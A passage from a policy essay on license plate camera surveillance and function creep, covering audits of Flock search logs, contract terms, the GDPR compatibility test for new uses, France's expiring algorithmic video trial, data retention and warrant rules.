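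Under the GDPR, European privacy regulators can demand documents, order an organisation to stop using personal data and fine companies. Police and prosecutors come under separate rules, and regulators often have less power over them. In the Mainz case, the prosecutors admitted they had no legal basis for using Luca data, and the state's data protection commissioner lodged a formal objection. The prosecutors' superiors in Koblenz later judged the access lawful.

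Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilians audit its officers' license plate searches every quarter, uses software that flags irregular searches, and has promised a public transparency page. DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against license plate cameras, accepts that this is good oversight by American standards but points out that the civilians do not review outside agencies' searches of Bluffton's cameras. In El Cajon, a panel that reviewed only the city's own officers' searches would have covered 46,371 searches and missed about 16.5 million by outside agencies.

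Bluffton's panel could still detect drift in its own department by comparing the purposes of searches with what the town approved. The town could also give the panel the Network Audit, although Flock's redactions have made it much less useful.

### Transparency pages

Flock also lets police departments publish a web page about their cameras that lists details such as the organisations with access and a shortened search log. Each department decides what appears. According to *The Burden of Compliance Shouldn't Stand in the Way of Public Safety* (van Pelt, 2025), since October 2025 departments have been able to remove both the search reason and the case number from the public log, which leaves little more than the time of each search.

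Flock's staff have dismissed the value of the public log. In 2024 an employee told the police chief of Ridgecrest, California, that "there is nothing the public can gain from this report". She added that if officers weren't consistently using case numbers, this "may be a reason to hide the Search Audit". Nine months later, another employee sent the same text to Prosser, so it seems to have been a standard email. A department can therefore hide the log when it would show that officers are not following the rules.

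Transparency pages still have some value. Kent did not give UWCHR its sharing report, but its page showed that the Postal Inspection Service and the US Marshals Service had access. An outsider who saves a dated copy every month can also see when an organisation joins the list or a column disappears.

### The case against publishing logs

A suspect who finds his number plate in a published log learns that the police are looking for him. A woman who has fled a violent partner may be in the log because officers were trying to find her. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that several departments released logs without removing the plates, exposing millions of people and many active investigations. In an email quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, Flock said seeing searches displayed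 publicly could raise "understandable concerns about officer safety, investigative integrity" and other matters.

Publication can also make the log less informative. According to 404 Media's *Police told to be as vague as permissible*, a police intelligence centre in the Houston area told officers to give vague reasons for Flock searches so that records requests would not reveal sensitive information. If officers follow that advice, a department's own auditors will also find it harder to detect a new use.

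But hiding everything in the logs would also protect dishonest officers. In Milwaukee, an alleged victim looked up their own plate on a website that publishes Flock logs. Kilmer reports in Urban Milwaukee that, according to a log covering two months of 2025, an officer had searched for his partner's ex 55 times. After the alleged victim complained, investigators found that he had also searched for his partner 124 times. He had entered "investigation" as the reason for every search, so only the plate field revealed the misuse.

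A department can preserve that clue by replacing each plate with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same plate. A reader can then see that an officer searched for one car 55 times, but not whose car it was. There are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, so someone with a good graphics card could calculate the ordinary hashes for all of them in minutes. The calculation should therefore include a secret key, held by an independent body that tells drivers the codes for their own plates if they prove that they own the cars. If every town uses a different key, however, nobody can follow searches for one car across towns' logs.

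Delaying release would also help. If a department published its log after six months, many of the investigations would be over by then. It could withhold entries from open cases for longer, provided it published the number withheld. The delay would matter little to an analyst, because drift usually develops slowly, but it would do more harm to a stalking victim, who would learn of the searches six months late.

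Monthly counts by category are the safest thing to publish. They would have exposed Buford's residency checks without identifying a family, and Flock's compulsory list of offence types makes the counts easy to produce in California. But any false or misleading label in the log carries over into the counts. It seems best to publish the counts promptly, release the hashed log after a delay, and give an independent auditor the full log to check whether the categories are right.

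### What to put in the contract

A buyer should secure outside access before it signs, because some contracts make disclosure harder. An agreement in Johnston, Iowa, requires the city to tell Flock when someone requests information that the contract treats as confidential, then give the company at least ten days to go to court. A contract that keeps outside checks possible would include these terms:

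- The buyer owns the log, and the vendor delivers it every month as a spreadsheet or similar file. The buyer then can't tell a researcher that no record exists because nobody has run a report.
- The contract lists every field in the log, including the user, the plate, the reason, the case number and the networks searched. The vendor may not remove a field without the buyer's written consent. Flock's "devices searched" column disappeared between November 2024 and February 2025, and later disappeared again, according to HaveIBeenFlocked.
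- Outside agencies' searches appear in the same detail as the buyer's own. In August 2026 Flock said customers could share data for some purposes, such as finding missing people, while refusing it for others, such as immigration enforcement, according to The Record. The buyer can't check whether an outside officer gave a false reason if the log omits the reason.
- Nobody may alter an entry. The vendor must record any correction separately, with a date. van Pelt, in *The 250,000+ Camera "City-Wide" Network*, describes an "ICE detainer" search by a Missouri drug task force that the log says covered 257,806 devices. A note in the entry blames a bug and says that nobody accessed data from the extra cameras. That may be true, but nobody outside Flock can check it.
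- The sharing report names every organisation that can search the data, with the date its access began and the setting that allows it. It includes those that get in through statewide or nationwide sharing.
- The vendor may not delay a response to a records request. If it believes that the law protects a trade secret, it can say so within the normal deadline.
- Independent experts may test the cameras and the audit software, and publish what they find. UWCHR notes that Flock, unlike its major competitors, has refused to let independent security analysts test its devices.
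- An auditor whom the police department did not choose gets the full log, the settings and a sample of case files every year, and reports directly to the council.
- If the vendor breaks any of these terms, the buyer can end the contract without a penalty and keep a complete copy of the log.

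## Judging a new use and deciding what to do

An auditor with the full log can tell a council that its cameras have a new use, but not whether to stop it. If searches for an unfamiliar purpose rise from zero to 40 in a month, the officers may be looking for vehicles with loud exhausts or for elderly people who have wandered away from a care home. Somebody has to judge the use itself, and European law has a test for this that is also helpful where the law doesn't apply.

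### The compatibility test

The test is in Article 6(4) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR. An organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose can skip the test if the people concerned consent. It can also skip it if a law allows the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as public security. Otherwise it must consider at least these five factors:

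1. any link between the original purpose and the new one
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
3. the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health or criminal convictions
4. the possible consequences for those people
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The regulation does not specify how much weight each factor carries. The fullest guidance predates the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), written by a body of European data-protection regulators, explains a very similar list of factors and applies it to 22 examples. It recommends comparing what people understood the purposes to be, as well as the wording, because judging by wording alone would give organisations a reason to draft their purposes in ever more legalistic ways to leave room for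 new uses.

Suppose a town council in the EU reads number plates to bill drivers who enter the centre, and keeps the records for 30 days. The police ask for today's sightings of one car, because a witness saw a missing seven-year-old get into it. The council's school admissions office asks for a month of sightings of 140 cars, to check which applicants live in the catchment area. Assume nobody has consented and no law covers either request.

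The link is weak in both cases, since neither finding a child nor allocating school places has much to do with a road charge. *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a legal guide, quotes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required a "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link". Catching drivers who use fake plates to avoid the charge would probably meet that standard. The Working Party accepted a similar use by an electricity network, which wanted to search smart-meter readings for signs of tampering by customers.

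The context also counts against both requests, because drivers can't enter the centre without passing a camera, and the Working Party wants a stricter assessment when people had little choice. But a reasonable driver's expectations matter too. Most drivers would probably expect the council to help find a child, while few parents would expect a road charge to affect their daughter's school place.

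Location data is sensitive, so the amount matters. A few hours of one car's movements reveal much less than a month of 140 families' trips to clinics, churches and relatives.

The possible consequences favour the police request most clearly. The Working Party counts benefits as well as harms, and approved of a vehicle registry that gave car owners' details to a manufacturer so it could warn them of a dangerous fault. In the police request, the sightings might save the child's life, though the police might also stop a grandfather taking her home. Under the school request, a child could lose her place because of a misleading pattern.

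This has apparently happened in Alsip, Illinois. According to Hoodline's *Alsip mom says plate reader data kept daughter out of school* (2026), a school district repeatedly rejected a girl's registration because software showed the family's car at Chicago addresses overnight in July and August 2025. Techdirt's *ALPR Tech Now Preventing Parents From Enrolling Their Kids In School* quotes an email in which the district acknowledged that the mother owned a house within its boundaries. She says she had lent out the car. The district had signed a 36-month, $41,904 contract for the data service, CLEAR. Thomson Reuters, which sells CLEAR, warns in *Modernizing student residency verification* that people borrow and share vehicles, and that plate data should not be the sole basis for a residency decision.

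Good safeguards can partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere. The council could give the police only the sightings of that one plate, record the disclosure and require them to delete the data if it proves irrelevant. The admissions office could first ask for a tenancy agreement or a utility bill, and use plate data only when it had a specific reason to suspect a false address. It would also have to warn parents on the application form and let them explain the result. Together, these safeguards would change the request itself, because the office would need data on perhaps three cars instead of 140.

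### Where judges could differ

The missing-child request probably passes and the school request probably fails, but a reasonable judge could disagree about either.

A strict judge might not accept the police request as compatible with the original purpose. The Working Party repeatedly found that police use of data collected for commercial or administrative purposes was incompatible, and could be lawful only under a law that met strict conditions. On this view, the council should help find the child under a law written for emergencies, rather than by treating police work as part of road charging. Otherwise, the police could use the same reasoning to justify a later request about a stolen bicycle.

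The strict view seems right for the school request, mainly because the admissions office has easier ways to check an address and no reason to suspect most of the 140 families. A lenient judge could cite the Working Party's example of a council that wanted to search housing-grant claims for overcrowded flats without fire precautions. The Working Party called this case borderline, partly because the council was responsible for both the grants and the safety of homes. Our council is responsible for schools as well as roads, and a family that lies about its address takes a place from one that told the truth. But the school request is closer to another example, in which tax authorities wanted smart-meter readings to find people living in homes declared empty. The Working Party considered that use incompatible.

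### What the test leaves out

The organisation that wants the new use carries out the assessment itself. If its staff already regard residency checks as normal, they will probably conclude that parents expect them. A regulator can overrule the assessment later, but only if it hears about the use.

The test also applies to only one new use at a time. A council could approve ten of them over five years, each with a tolerable link to road charging and decent safeguards, and end up with a general system for checking on residents. The council should therefore list the uses it has already approved beside each new request and judge them together.

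The largest gap is in policing, because the GDPR does not govern most police work on crime. A separate EU directive lets police reuse data for another law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. A force that collected number plates to find stolen cars can therefore start using them to look for other offenders without considering the five factors. American police face no general test of this kind. A town can still consider the five factors before it agrees to a new use. It should also ask whether the people affected would have wanted a chance to object, a question that follows from Koops's definition of function creep.

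### Six responses and their costs

If the new use fails the test, or nobody has yet applied it, the organisation has several ways to respond.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the user | One person seems to have broken the rules | A detective may lose access during an urgent case |
| Block the use | The baseline excludes it, or nobody has approved it | Some good searches stop too, and some users relabel theirs |
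| Ask the original approving body again | The use may be worthwhile | The decision takes weeks or months |
| Change the law | An existing legal power overrides the promise | It is slow, and legislators may widen the use instead |
| Delete the data | The purpose no longer requires it | Nobody can undo it, and evidence may disappear |
| End the contract | The organisation cannot control the system | The useful functions go too |

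Suspending users, whether manually or through automatic lockouts, does little about institutional drift. If a school district's police chief wants residency checks, a colleague will run them while the suspended officer is away. Blocking the use treats everyone alike and is easy to reverse, so it is usually the best first step while the approving body decides whether to allow it.

Going back to the approving body repairs function creep most directly, because it allows the debate that was missing. The council may well approve the new use. It should hear from the people affected as well as from the department. It should also see the original baseline, or it will compare the proposal only with what officers already do.

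Sometimes the council lacks the power to keep its promise. Singapore and Western Australia had to pass laws to restrict police access to contact-tracing data, because existing police powers overrode what ministers had said.

Deleting data protects people even if future officials want to break the promise, but never collecting it, as with the decentralised contact-tracing apps, protects them better. Before deleting anything, the organisation should give an independent auditor a copy of the usage log. Otherwise it could destroy evidence of drift in the name of privacy. Defendants may also need some of the records for an appeal.

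A town that ends its contract can still replace the cameras with another company's. Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, an article from the French data-protection regulator's research unit, notes that Axon, Motorola and Verkada sell similar systems. If the town switches but keeps its vague purpose and sharing habits, it will probably have the same problem again.

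### Deciding before the alarm

When it adopts the system, the organisation should choose the trigger and the person who must act on it. At that point nobody depends on the new use or can cite a sympathetic case for it. After an alarm, the police can point to a burglar they caught with an unapproved search, and a councillor who wants to stop such searches has to argue against that arrest.

A usable rule for an American town might read:

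- If the monthly count includes one search for an excluded use, the town clerk blocks that use within two working days.
- She sends the entries to the council and an outside auditor within a week.
- The council holds a public vote within 60 days.
- If it doesn't vote, the block stays.

The clerk suits this job because she gains nothing from the searches. She needs the authority to change the settings without asking the police chief. The last line is probably the most important, because councils are busy and postpone awkward votes. Without it, the new use would continue just because the council hadn't discussed it.

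One search is a low threshold for a review, and the search will sometimes be a typing error. Reviewing an error takes the clerk half an hour. For a use that the baseline neither allows nor excludes, the town could wait until there have been five searches in a quarter.

### Expiry dates

Unlike a trigger, an expiry date forces a new decision even if nobody notices a change, because permission ends unless the approving body renews it. In France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance, one expiry date took effect and legislators moved another.

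The software analyses footage from public cameras and alerts security staff to events specified in advance, such as an abandoned bag. A law of May 2023 temporarily allowed its use, as an experiment, at the 2024 Paris Olympics and other large sports and cultural events. The legislator Bouloux says in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a written question to the interior minister, that the trial ended in March 2025. The government had tried to extend it to 2027 through a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025.

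The expiry date worked in that permission lapsed and the government had to ask Parliament again, but it did not settle whether the software was any good. The council objected that the extension had too little to do with the rest of the bill, so the trial might have continued if the extension had been part of a more closely related bill.

Parliament later revived the trial until the end of 2027, this time citing the 2030 Winter Olympics, as the campaign group La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) recounts. In July 2026, it adopted a broad security law known as RIPOST, which extended the trial to 31 December 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

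RIPOST also widened the trial. The text adopted in July, published by the Sénat, adds buildings and other public places that are at particular risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list. Permission at an event lasts a month and can be renewed, but at a place permanently at risk it lasts as long as permission for the cameras. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, fears almost permanent surveillance and points out that officials have already judged Taylor Swift concerts risky enough.

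In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that the extension strictly kept the trial's purposes. The wording supports this, because the software may still be used only to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, but the places and periods have changed. Usefully, the law requires officials to suspend a permission as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold. This works only if someone keeps checking the conditions at each place.

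The evidence did not clearly support either side. A Sénat report on security at the Paris Games found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the trial permanent or abandoning it, but found reasons to prolong it. In an Assemblée nationale committee, one legislator supported an extension for much the same reason but said a trial should not go on forever. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, legislators from the green group, instead proposed keeping the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked.

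An unclear result can always justify another trial, so a weak evaluation can keep a system running longer than a clearly negative one would. The original approval should say what evidence will be enough to renew it, who will gather that evidence, and that permission ends if the evidence falls short. It should also require a vote on renewal separate from other measures. RIPOST combined the cameras with harsher penalties for unlicensed raves, which attracted much of the attention, so legislators who wanted those penalties had to vote for the cameras too.

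Each French extension was public, so none is function creep by itself. La Quadrature du Net objects to the sequence, which it calls a strategy of small steps that prevents a real debate. A legislature could address this by comparing each proposed renewal with the 2023 law as well as the latest version.

### Keeping less data

Even a careful council will miss some new uses. The simplest way to limit the harm from those it misses is to keep less data.

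In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period for plate records from 30 days to seven. If a camera photographs *r* vehicles a day, it has 30*r* records in storage under the old default and 7*r* under the new one. The reduction is

(30*r* − 7*r*) / 30*r* = 23/30, or about 77%.

By one campaign site's estimate, Flock's cameras take 20 billion photographs a month. If every customer cut its retention period from 30 days to seven, the number of stored records would fall from 20 billion to about 4.7 billion.

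The actual reduction will be much smaller at first, because existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change. If customers with a quarter of the cameras switched from 30 days to seven, the total would fall by about 19%. Any customer can also choose a longer period where the law allows it. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) suggests that cost may discourage some towns from doing so, since Flock has sometimes charged for longer storage, but it also asks what would stop the company from reversing the change. A town that wants a seven-day limit should put it in its own rules.

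Langley defended the new default by saying that when officers search without a full plate number, they do so within a week more than 90% of the time. That suggests investigators would lose little when looking for, say, a red pickup with a roof rack. The figure doesn't show how often they need older records of a car whose plate they already know, and those searches reveal the most about one driver.

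Deleting data quickly makes some new uses impractical. Alsip's school district relied on sightings from two summer months, which a single search could not have returned if the system kept records for only seven days. An official could still search every week and save the results, but that takes planning, and the log would show the repeated searches.

France is moving the other way. La Quadrature du Net reports that RIPOST extends the retention of plate data to a year and lets officials consult past records outside a judicial investigation. The law also opens the data to the intelligence services, which in effect gives them a new surveillance technique, according to Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026).

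Flock's shorter default has an exception called Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve specific records for an active investigation. Some exception is necessary, because a murder trial may take place years after the murder. The ACLU, which recommends keeping plate data for only 48 hours, says the value of the change depends on what Evidence Mode preserves. If it keeps only the results that police identify as possible evidence in a specific case, the change may be good. If it keeps everything that a search covers, a single nationwide search could preserve records from thousands of towns, and Flock might end up storing more than before. Even keeping only the matches would preserve the movements of many people whom nobody suspects, because a search for a red pickup also returns unrelated red pickups. A town should ask which records Evidence Mode keeps before it relies on the seven-day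 figure.

### Filtering by offence

With the offence filter that Flock announced in August, a city could let other agencies search its cameras for stolen vehicles, for example, but not for immigration enforcement. The ACLU doubts that the filter will work, because officers bypassed Flock's earlier ones.

That objection is strongest for officers who know they are breaking a rule. In cases of drift, people who regard the new use as normal often describe it honestly, as Buford's school police did. A filter would block such a search at the first attempt and notify the officer that the other city does not allow it. Some officers would then pick another label, so the city should look for sudden growth in any permitted category.

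Broad categories are harder to fix. The Texas sheriff's office described its abortion search as a search for a missing person. Nearly every city would allow missing-person searches, so a city might have allowed this one.

### Warrants and speed

EFF says police should at least need a warrant from a judge to search past plate records for a specific vehicle. It compares such a search to going back in time to follow the driver. Even with a warrant rule, the town would have to count searches by purpose to notice a trend, because a judge sees one application at a time.

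The main police argument against a general warrant rule is that it would slow urgent searches. A child in a stranger's car may be 60 miles away within an hour, and a detective who has to write an application and find a judge loses part of that hour. Langley says that in July 2026 Flock helped detect more than 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many cases depended on past records. Police presumably found many of the stolen cars through hot-list alerts, which would not require a warrant under EFF's rule.

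The number of searches is also a problem. Officers searched San Jose's records almost four million times in a year, and judges would need about 900 hours a day to review them at five minutes each. Police could reasonably call that unworkable. EFF could reply that the number is so high because searching takes no effort, and that officers would drop most of the searches if they had to justify them to a judge.

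An emergency exception would answer most of the argument about speed. It could work like the one Flock plans for its case codes, but with a judge reviewing each search within, say, two days. The detective could look for the missing child immediately and explain the search afterwards, while a school official with a list of 140 families would have to wait for a judge's approval.
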